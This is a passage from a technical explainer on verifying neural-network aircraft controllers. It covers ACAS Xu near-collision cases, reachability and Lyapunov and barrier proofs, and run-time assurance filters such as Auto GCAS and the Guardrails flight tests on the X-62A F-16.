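All ten properties concern a single calculation, in which the network takes in one situation and produces one set of scores. In flight, the network's advice changes the aircraft's heading, and so the next situation, once a second for a minute or more. Katz and colleagues recognised that the properties don't cover this sequence and suggested combining their method with one that checks whether following the advice avoids collisions.

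Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks and the motion of both aircraft together. To make the problem as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

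Their method starts from the collision and works backwards:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active.

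If the search gets back to that distance, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision. To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before giving it to the network. Rounding slightly changes the controller, so they replayed each encounter on the original networks without it. Their first search, with 1.27 million cells, usually found a genuine near-collision within a minute.

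In one encounter, the aircraft is flying at 114 feet a second when an intruder comes up from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet a second, about the speed of sound. If both held their course, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. Seven seconds in, the networks advise a right turn. They keep the aircraft turning through almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and after 61 seconds the two are 254 feet apart.

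Other encounters fail for different reasons. In one, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Extending the range might fix this, though it would probably require retraining. In another, the intruder flies at only 390 feet a second, and the advice switches from a left turn to a strong right turn late in the encounter. Bak and Tran suspect that the switch comes from the way the network receives angles. The direction of an intruder directly behind can be written as either 180 or −180 degrees. These values are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a tiny movement across that line causes a huge jump in the input.

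Many of these encounters involve an intruder several times faster than the aircraft it is overtaking, which must be rare. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters across the whole range of speeds and angles. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. When the vertical separation was changing, it was about one in 21 million. These results are compatible with those of Julian and colleagues, whose measures average over many encounters, because a system can prevent far more collisions than it causes and still cause some.

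The comparison also shows how much random testing can miss. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing vertical separation, no near-collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran did prove that the networks keep an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second safe from intruders at any speed up to 1,200. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, it applies to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet a second each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, and the danger zone is 1,000 feet across, so in principle they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to cover the time between checks.

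Proving that a network's advice satisfies a sensible rule at every step therefore does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because the rules do not cover where a series of turns will take it. Bak and Tran also assume ideal conditions. A near-collision under those conditions is strong evidence of a flaw, because real sensors and pilots are unlikely to remove it reliably, but a proof of safety under them is much weaker evidence that the real system is safe.

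### How a closed-loop proof works

Closed-loop verification treats the controller and the vehicle as one system. If xₜ is the state at step t, π the controller and f the vehicle's motion, then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) = g(xₜ)

The verifier follows a set of starting states X₀ at once. The reachable set X₁ = g(X₀) contains every state the vehicle could be in after one step. If none of the reachable sets up to step T includes an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for T steps from every starting state in X₀.

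Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute for a neural network and a realistic vehicle. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set avoids all unsafe states, the true set does too. If the larger set includes an unsafe state, the controller may be unsafe, or the approximation may be too loose.

A small example shows where the looseness comes from. Let x be a vehicle's distance in metres to one side of its path, and let the controller be a network with two ReLUs:

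next x = x + u, with u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

Suppose x starts anywhere from −1 to 1. Plain interval arithmetic computes the range of each part separately. Both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The vehicle therefore appears able to drift away from its path. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.5, and after ten steps it extends about 58 metres to either side.

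In reality, the vehicle can't do this. To reach 1.5 it would need x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same moment, but u is 0.5 only when x is −1. Interval arithmetic has lost the connection between the two. To restore it, split the range at zero:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU equals x and the second is 0. Then u = −0.5x and next x = 0.5x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second equals −x. Again u = −0.5x and next x = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.

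Together these give the true range, −0.5 to 0.5. Besides splitting, we have to keep the formula that links u to x. If we add separate ranges for x and u instead, the positive half gives x from 0 to 1 and u from −0.5 to 0, for a total from −0.5 to 1.

Large networks have too many ReLUs to split them all, so modern verifiers enclose each one between two straight lines and keep those lines as formulas in x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input runs from a negative number ℓ to a positive number h:

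αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ h(x − ℓ)/(h − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example, α = 1 gives next x ≤ 0.25x + 0.25, which is at most 0.5. This is the correct limit, and it is found without splitting. With α = 0 the limit is 1, so the accuracy of the limit depends on the choice of slope.

### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

Reachable sets usually cover a limited number of steps, and the excess tends to build up from one step to the next. A Lyapunov function can prove that a vehicle settles to its target however long it runs. It is a function V that is zero at the target x* and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step:

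V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

For the small example, V = x² works. Since next x = 0.5x, the next value of V is 0.25x², so V falls by 75 percent at every step. The vehicle also never leaves the range from −1 to 1, so the proof applies at every step and x settles to zero. Without splitting, the straight-line bounds would not have been enough, because at x = 0.1 they allow the next x to be as large as 0.275, which would make V rise.

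This is a stronger result than the proof for NASA's F-15B, which kept the errors bounded but left room for oscillation.

A barrier function proves that a vehicle never enters an unsafe state, whether or not it settles. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state the conditions for a vehicle whose motion is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f and g now describe its physics:

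- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
- ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

The first term in the last condition is the rate at which B changes as the vehicle moves. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there, so B may fall while it is positive but not once it reaches zero. A vehicle that starts with B at or above zero therefore can't enter the unsafe region. Suppose a vehicle moves according to ẋ = −0.5x and any position more than 1 metre from the origin is unsafe. Then B = 1 − x² is a valid barrier, because its rate of change is x², which is never negative. Engineers also use barrier functions as filters that correct a controller's commands in real time.

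For a real vehicle, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V or B, because a network can learn to satisfy the conditions at thousands of sample points. A verifier then searches for points where the conditions fail and adds them to the training data. The network is retrained and checked again until the verifier finds no failures. The proof comes from the final check, which must cover every point in the region.

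### What verifiers can handle

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It first searches for a counterexample, which takes little computation. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole region in one pass. If these are too loose, it splits the region into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit better, and checks tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It can handle the vehicle's equations, the controller and the Lyapunov function as a single formula, as long as it has bounds for each operation.

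*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks a Lyapunov function made of ReLUs by finding every region in which the function is linear and checking each region separately. Within a region, the function is positive everywhere if it is positive at every corner, so this part of the check is very quick. The paper reports finding the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. In one example, a network with 8 units divides a two-dimensional space into 16 regions. The program finds violations in 10 of them, and these violations then guide further training. The method assumes that the combined dynamics of the vehicle and controller have no abrupt changes in slope, an assumption that a controller made of ReLUs would often violate.

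Many of the worked examples have only two state variables, for good reason. Henzinger and colleagues point out that checking a region on a grid becomes exponentially harder as variables are added. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. MonoRace's network took 24 inputs. Verifiers that split the region only where necessary do better than a plain grid, but they still have this problem. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the conditions during operation instead, and only for the states the vehicle could reach in the next moments. This takes far less work but gives no assurance before the vehicle sets off, and each check has to finish before the next is due.

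Cameras make matters worse, because the controller's input is now an image. A verifier needs a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce in a given state. Researchers use a second neural network for this, one that generates images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The state is just distance and speed. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second, with layers of 400 and 300 units, sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each one safe or find a failure in it:

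| Images | Method | Proved safe | Found a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | best earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A complete answer for two state variables and a tiny greyscale image took the equivalent of six weeks on one high-end graphics processor. Finishing the colour version was estimated to take about 3,600 hours in total.

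Most of the failures begin in states from which no controller could have stopped the car. At full braking, the simulated car slows by 7.93 m/s², so from a speed v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. That is more than the available distance in about 32 percent of the starting states. Failures caused by the controller itself make up only a few percent of the cells.

The quality of the images matters more. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the simulator's own images, the grey images used in the complete proof scored 0.449, while the colour images, which came from a newer type of model, scored 0.823. The complete proof therefore covers the less realistic images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the image model and that nothing formally connects that model to a real camera.

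The researchers took the braking controller from earlier work, where it had been trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and did not retrain it to make it easier to verify. For the colour version, however, they replaced the image-reading network with a simpler type. In a separate test with about ten hours of computing for each network, they completed proofs for 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original type at full size. But the simpler network's average error in distance was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original. That loss of accuracy is acceptable in a task where distances run up to 60 metres, but it may not be in one that needs fine judgement.

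### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If a network is retrained after a proof fails, the whole proof has to be redone, because retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere, including in situations that were already safe. The ACAS Xu engineers planned to respond to failed proofs by retraining.

Preventing an accident can also require forbidding actions taken well before it. A car heading for a wall at high speed may have no good action left if it failed to brake three seconds earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair method designed around this problem. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. Such a controller can learn by the same methods as a neural network, but it reduces exactly to a logic circuit,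 and engineers can change its action in one cell without affecting any other.

ReachECO follows the reachable states forward until some lead to an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action that would keep the vehicle safe. If there isn't one, it goes back a step and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on. When it finds a repair, it changes only the cells involved and resumes the proof from the earliest step the change affects. Sometimes two repairs require different actions in the same cell, and the method has to find a combination that satisfies both. If it gets back to the start without finding a repair, it reports the result as unknown.

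Kresse and colleagues prove that the method always finishes and that any controller it certifies is safe under its model of the vehicle. They repaired unsafe controllers for three simulated tasks, namely cruise control, docking and moving a car in two dimensions. They say controllers of this type have performed about as well as ordinary neural networks, even on hard simulated tasks such as controlling a humanoid robot. If so, a repairable controller need not perform much worse than an ordinary one. But existing controllers that are ordinary networks, such as MonoRace's, would have to be retrained in the new form.

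### What every proof assumes

A verifier's proof that a controller is safe depends on a model of the vehicle, limits on disturbances and sensor errors, and a definition of "safe". The small ReLU example shows what happens when the model or either limit is wrong.

In the vehicle model, a command u moves the vehicle by exactly u. If the actuator is k times as strong, the next x is (1 − 0.5k)x. The vehicle settles for any k between 0 and 4. At k = 4 it swings from side to side forever, and above that the swings grow. A proof for k = 1 does not establish this limit, which is the gain margin that engineers measure for conventional controllers. Real vehicles differ from their models, as the weaker pitch response of NASA's F/A-18 showed.

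If a gust can also push the vehicle up to 0.1 metres at each step, its distance from the path after each step is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so V is certain to fall only while x is more than 0.2 metres from zero. The vehicle then settles to within 0.2 metres of its path rather than on it. If gusts can exceed 0.5 metres, the vehicle may leave the range from −1 to 1, and the proof no longer applies.

Sensor errors have a similar effect. An error of up to 0.1 metres in the measured position adds up to 0.05 metres to each step. This is harmless as long as the limit is right, but MonoRace's saturated accelerometer shows that a sensor's error can far exceed any limit a designer would have considered reasonable. In ACAS Xu, sensor uncertainty also changes the calculation. The full system calculates scores for several possible positions of the intruder and combines them, while Reluplex checked the scores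 for one exact position at a time. A proved rule is therefore certain to hold for the full system only if it covers all the possible positions.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail to hold on a processor that rounds numbers. Tiny differences between processors were enough to change the results of some simulated F-16 dogfights.

The definition of "safe" is the hardest of these to check, because there is no measurement to compare it with. Katz and colleagues found 35 networks that broke a rule, and then decided that the rule was wrong. Bak and Tran's overtaking encounter is more difficult to judge, because the result depends on which requirement is used. The ACAS Xu networks may well meet a requirement to reduce the total number of collisions, but they fail a requirement never to steer an aircraft into a collision that would not otherwise have happened. People have to decide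 which requirement matters, although a verifier can test either.

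## Limiting an unverified controller in flight: the Guardrails tests on an F-16

A proof made before flight has to cover every situation in which the network might act. Run-time assurance reduces what engineers have to prove by adding a second, simpler system that corrects any command that would break a limit. The proof then only has to cover that system. In September 2024 such a system, called Guardrails, flew on the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which learned agents had fought practice dogfights. It kept the aircraft within limits on g, altitude and position while the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Because the pilot was human, the tests provide only limited evidence of how well Guardrails would work with a neural network.

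### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system without endangering it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the architecture's three parts. An unverified high-performance controller normally commands the vehicle, and a verified high-assurance controller serves as the backup. A decision module switches to the backup before the vehicle reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it, and switches back afterwards.

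*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula:

- u_act = u_des, if the predicted next state under u_des is in the safe set C_S
- u_act = u_b, otherwise

Here u_des is the command from the unverified controller, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is what the vehicle receives.

Most of the difficulty is in defining the safe set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at the moment. A car too close to a wall to brake in time is still in the constraint set but has already left the safe set.

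The same reasoning gives the height at which a monitor must pull an aircraft out of a descent. Suppose the aircraft is sinking at speed s, its pull-up produces an upward acceleration a, and τ seconds pass before the pull-up takes effect. It then needs a height above the floor of

sτ + s²/(2a)

At a sink rate of 100 m/s, with 30 m/s² of acceleration and half a second of delay, the aircraft needs 50 + 167, or about 217 metres, to stop descending. If the engineers count on only 15 m/s², the figure is 50 + 333, or about 383 metres. Even if the aircraft can manage the stronger pull, a monitor set to the lower figure intervenes 167 metres higher, and the unverified controller can't use that airspace at that sink rate.

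Overestimating the aircraft's pull-up acceleration has worse consequences than underestimating it. If the monitor uses a figure of 30 m/s² and the aircraft achieves only 15, the pull-up starts at 217 metres and the aircraft is still sinking at about 71 m/s when it goes through the floor.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance as a formula, or leave it implicit and have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state at every step. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, a formula is quick to check in operation, but for a complicated vehicle it is hard to find and usually covers less than the true safe set. A simulation adapts easily when the terrain or a boundary changes, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The simulated manoeuvre must also end in a state the vehicle can hold indefinitely, such as a stop for a car, a circling path for an aeroplane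 or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

The safety proof does not depend on how the unverified controller works, so it stays the same when a network grows or changes. This is the method's main attraction for learned controllers, though regulators would have to accept a verified monitor in place of a verified controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the controller itself, and that a monitor is meant to add to it.

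### Ground-collision avoidance, the version in service

F-16s have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. In this case, the unverified controller is the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover at 12,500 feet, at 11,000 and again at 9,000. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

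The fall averaged more than 270 m/s. Gravity offsets 1 g of a 5 g pull, leaving about 4 g, or 39 m/s², to stop the descent. By the formula above, stopping takes more than 950 metres of height even with no delay. A steep dive takes more because part of the pull acts horizontally.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision. At the last instant, it commands a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. The pilot can override it. The system acts late by design, because fighters fly low on purpose and frequent false alarms would give pilots good reason to switch it off.

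The evidence for Auto GCAS is unusually good. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports that 103 test flights, completed in 2010, included 1,670 automatic pull-ups with no failures. If those pull-ups were representative and independent, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 550 would fail.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by the system in service by July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 11 and 12, and Lockheed Martin puts them at 12 and 13. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than its backers expected.

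These counts can't give a success rate, because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any pull-ups that weren't needed. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground is a different kind of estimate. But Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, said the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the Air Force models that carried it, which suggests that they were no longer hitting the ground regularly.

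Auto GCAS's task is also easier than monitoring a learned controller would be. Terrain is fixed and mapped, the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere, and pilots hardly ever try to fly into the ground. A half-trained agent, however, could reach the limits set for it many times in one flight.

Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground. In 2017, AFRL and its partners flew a system that covers both ground and mid-air collisions, but it requires each aircraft to report its position and speed over a fast, encrypted data link. AFRL writes that no suitable link was available, although mid-air collisions account for roughly 24 percent of F-16 losses.

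A monitor must also be able to command the flight controls. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight-control computers, and NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes years of work on a hybrid computer that would let Auto GCAS do this. The aircraft did not yet have it when one crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. According to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), the United States released new flight software for joint testing that July. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel has also ordered Auto GCAS for its F-16s.

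### Filtering a command instead of replacing it

When Auto GCAS activates, it replaces all of the pilot's commands. That is fine if the pilot is unconscious, but frequent takeovers would ruin a dogfight or a low-level test. A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires.

The usual design uses a control barrier function, which is a barrier function h(x) for a vehicle whose command is still open. The filter in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* chooses the command u that minimises

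‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the pilot's command already meets this barrier condition, it passes through unchanged.

Suppose h is the height above a floor, and α(h) = 0.3h. The aircraft may then sink at up to 100 m/s at 333 metres, 30 m/s at 100 metres, and not at all at the floor. An aircraft that follows this limit down from 333 metres must at first reduce its sink rate at 0.3 × 100 = 30 m/s², the most the pull-up in the earlier example could give. With α(h) = 0.5h, the filter would not intervene in a 100 m/s descent until 200 metres, and the aircraft would then need 50 m/s². Because the aircraft could not pull up that hard, the filter could no longer guarantee that it would stay above the floor.

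*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* states that engineers lose the formal guarantee if they clip the filter's output to what the aircraft can deliver, or relax the safety condition so that some command always satisfies it. The gentler rule stays within the aircraft's ability but starts at 333 metres, twice the height a full pull-up would need with no delay.

### How Guardrails finds its safe set

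Guardrails avoids this problem by starting from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, published in March 2026, builds the safe set in three steps:

1. Write each limit as a function that is positive while the aircraft respects it. For a floor, this is altitude minus minimum altitude. The smallest of these functions is h(x), so h is negative as soon as any one limit is broken.
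2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state x for T seconds. Call the state after θ seconds φ_b(θ, x).
3. Find the lowest value of h along the way, and check that the manoeuvre ends in a backup set, where another function h_b is positive and the aircraft can remain.

These combine into one number:

h_I(x) = min { lowest h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T, h_b(φ_b(T, x)) }

The safe set contains every state where h_I is zero or more. From any such state, the aircraft can fly the backup manoeuvre, stay within every limit on the way and finish somewhere it can stay. Partway through the backup, the rest of the manoeuvre still meets these conditions, so the backup never takes the aircraft out of the safe set.

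Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

The blending factor λ is close to zero when the margin h_I is large and reaches one when the margin is gone. The constant β sets how early the backup starts to act. With the margin in metres and β set to 0.01, for example, the backup would supply 5 percent of the command at 300 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and 90 percent at 10 metres.

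The proof depends on what happens at the boundary, where λ is exactly one and only the backup's command reaches the aircraft. The backup can't take the aircraft out of the safe set, so the aircraft stays there no matter what the pilot commands. Guardrails also doesn't solve an optimisation problem or need the gradient of h_I, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft. This helps it run in real time on a model with eight variables.

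The backup on the X-62A was a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter, although a backup could also be a return to level flight. A level turn keeps the aircraft between an altitude floor and ceiling and takes it away from a boundary ahead. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at the boundary has to start turning at least that far away.

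### Fourteen test points

The tests took place between 9 and 20 September 2024, over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, which covered these cases:

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | pulled hard on the stick | command stopped at 4 g; measured load went over by a fraction of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 feet | tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | aircraft stayed between them, bobbing gently near the floor |
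| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | flew straight at it, then rolled toward it for about 25 seconds | aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| Geofence and floor | approached both at once, about 5 degrees nose-down | aircraft banked about 60 degrees and pulled 1 to 3 g; pilot then took over |
| Geofence, altitude and g | attacked the limits repeatedly, once for ten minutes | fence and floor held; small g overshoots |

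In one of the last runs, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees along the fence. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so it was close to the 4 g limit. Later in the run, the pilot reached the floor while turning hard back toward the fence with the nose down, and pulled back on the stick. Guardrails let the aircraft climb but capped the load at 4 g.

The floor was thousands of feet up and the fence was only a line on a map, so a successful attack would have spoiled a test without hurting anyone. The pilot also tested the limits harder than most controllers would, since few are designed to break them.

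But 14 successes in 14 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19 percent, even if we treat the test points as independent trials of the same thing. The aircraft also slightly exceeded the g limit. Guardrails enforced that limit by clipping the command, without any prediction, because in its model the load rises smoothly to the commanded value without overshooting. The real aircraft's response is more complicated. The developers of Guardrails say they could remove the overshoots by clipping a little earlier or by using a better model.

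That model treats the aircraft as a point, with no wind and zero angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). The proof is exact for this simplified aircraft. Applying it to the X-62A assumes that the simplification leaves out nothing that matters to these limits, and the flights are the evidence for that assumption.

### Switching, filtering and blending

The aircraft bobbed near the floor because of how Guardrails blended the pilot's commands with the backup's. As the pilot pushed down, the margin shrank and the backup pulled up harder. The aircraft then rose, the margin grew, and the pilot's command got through again. A steeper blending function would have damped this motion but left the pilot with less control near the limit, so the developers decided against it. They also found that Guardrails became active relatively far above the floor, which reflects the same caution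 as the cautious monitor's 383 metres.

Jäger and colleagues compare the alternatives and find something wrong with all of them:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switching (Simplex) | simple check, little computing in flight | takes over too early if the known safe set is small |
| Filtering | smallest change to the command | can flicker on and off near the limit; may find no solution in time, or none at all |
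| Blending | smooth commands | two opposite commands can cancel out; hard to prove safe; may act early |
| Predicting all reachable states in flight | considers only the present situation | heavy computing, with errors that accumulate |

Blended commands can cancel each other. If the pilot commands a left roll of 60 degrees a second toward a fence, the backup commands a right roll at the same rate, and λ is one half, the aircraft doesn't roll at all and carries on as it was. In Guardrails this can't last, because the margin keeps shrinking and λ keeps rising until the backup takes over. With a blending function that lacked this property, the aircraft could fly into the fence. Jäger and colleagues are right that blending in general is hard to prove safe, but the proof for Guardrails is short because the method forces λ to one at the edge.

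Switching can cause a problem similar to the bobbing. If the decision module returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call unlatched switching, an agent that keeps commanding a dive will dive again, and control may switch back and forth many times a minute. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until some release condition holds. This prevents the rapid switching but delays the mission.

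Jäger and colleagues prefer switching and try to make it less cautious by using several backup controllers, since each can recover the vehicle from different states. They do the heavy calculations beforehand. Their decision module then took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst on a small wheeled robot, which is a much easier vehicle to do this for than an F-16. The module kept the robot's learned path-follower safe.

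### Putting a network in the pilot's place

The Guardrails formula does not depend on where u_des comes from, so the proof would be the same for a neural network. I therefore expect no difference at the boundary itself.

 The uncertainty lies in what the network would do after an intervention.

When the backup takes effect, the aircraft stops following the network's commands and may enter states that never came up in training. A human pilot understands why the stick has stopped working, but a network may keep repeating the command that caused the intervention, so that the aircraft stays safe but the backup has to intervene throughout the flight. Training the network with the filter switched on should reduce this, though the network might then come to depend on the filter.

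The X-62A's agents have flown under its safety trips, and Jäger and colleagues' learned path-follower ran on a real robot, but in both cases the safety system replaces the learned controller completely when it intervenes. A shield can also adjust a network's commands without taking over. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) put a run-time shield around a network that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, which was required to hold a commanded airspeed at the end of each run. At every step, the shield predicted the next airspeed and added a margin based on the errors in its earlier predictions. If any throttle setting met the requirement across the resulting range of airspeeds, the shield chose one that did.

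In normal conditions, the network met the requirement every time, with or without the predictive shield. In the hardest test, which combined a changed aerodynamic model, sensor noise, delay and a sudden change of target speed, it succeeded in 12 of 20 runs without the shield and 19 of 20 with it. With a much simpler shield, which only limited how fast the throttle could move, it succeeded in 15. The predictive shield also slowed the response. When the target speed changed from 500 to 450 feet per second, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle with the shield and 2.3 seconds without it.

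The improvement is probably real, but the guarantee behind it is weak. Beirami and Islam set the margin to cover 70 percent of prediction errors, and measured those errors in normal conditions rather than the stressed ones where the shield was needed. The simulation also let only airspeed and engine power vary. Holding a speed tests performance more than safety, and is a very different task from keeping a manoeuvring fighter from hitting the ground.

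### What the Have Leash analysis found

Before flying a network inside such a system, engineers can look for ways the whole system might fail. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* for Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence. The test aircraft also has automatic safety trips below the filter and a safety pilot on board.

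In this method, analysts consider every signal between these parts and ask what would happen if it were wrong or missing, came too early or too late, or lasted too long. They then list the possible failures and the requirements to prevent them, without estimating how likely each failure is.

**Bad data** is the most troubling hazard, because the network, the filter and the trips all receive the same position reports. If the lead's reported position is wrong, the filter will keep the aircraft away from the wrong place. The safeguards in the analysis are for both aircraft to check whether the values are reasonable and for the safety pilot to look out of the window. Auto GCAS has the same weakness. After the Taiwanese crash, Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people should not blame the lack of Auto GCAS, because it depends on the mission computer and could not have worked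 if that computer had failed.

Small mistakes between components can be just as serious. If one component sends a speed of 500 feet per second and the next reads the number as knots, the commanded speed is 69 percent too high. A correct command can also arrive late because the calculation overran its time slot.

**A wrong model** matters when the aircraft flies outside the filter's design conditions, for example at a high angle of attack. Guardrails' model does not include angle of attack.

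**Limits can conflict.** Avoiding a collision with the lead may require crossing the geofence, or turning so hard that a safety trip disconnects both the filter and the network and hands the aircraft to the safety pilot mid-manoeuvre. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore require the filter to work entirely inside the trip limits, but leave open how much room it needs to avoid constant handovers. Guardrails handles conflicts by requiring a single backup manoeuvre to satisfy every limit at once. If no such manoeuvre exists, the safe set shrinks, possibly to nothing.

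**The filter does not cover every hazard.** Jet wash, the turbulent wake behind the lead, can make a following aircraft lose control. The filter in Have Leash does not account for it, so it could steer around the lead and into the wake. The designers leave avoiding the wake to the safety pilot. In some Guardrails tests, the X-62A lost speed rapidly, and the system did not stop this because its developers had not included airspeed among the limits. They suggest limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent it.

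**Sometimes no safe command is left.** An aircraft 100 metres above the floor and sinking at 100 m/s can't stay above it if pulling up takes 167 metres. A sound filter never lets the aircraft reach such a state, but the crew might switch it off, drift too close to the lead aircraft and switch it on again. The analysis requires a warning before the crew can do this, and an alert to the safety pilot whenever the filter can't find a safe command.

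The safety pilot is also the safeguard against jet wash, a failed filter and much of the bad data. The wingman in Have Leash has a safety pilot only because it is a test aircraft standing in for an uncrewed one.

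## Certifying learned functions in civil aircraft

The X-62A's agents flew with a test pilot on board who was ready to intervene. Airline passengers have not agreed to take part in a test, so the maker of a civil aircraft must convince a regulator beforehand that each system is safe enough. The methods for doing this are well established for conventional software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are still working out how to apply them to trained networks, and the proposals so far are far from covering a network that flies an airliner.

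### How rare a failure has to be

Engineers start by listing the ways a system could fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. They call each entry a failure condition and rank it by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. These are the usual limits for large airliners:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
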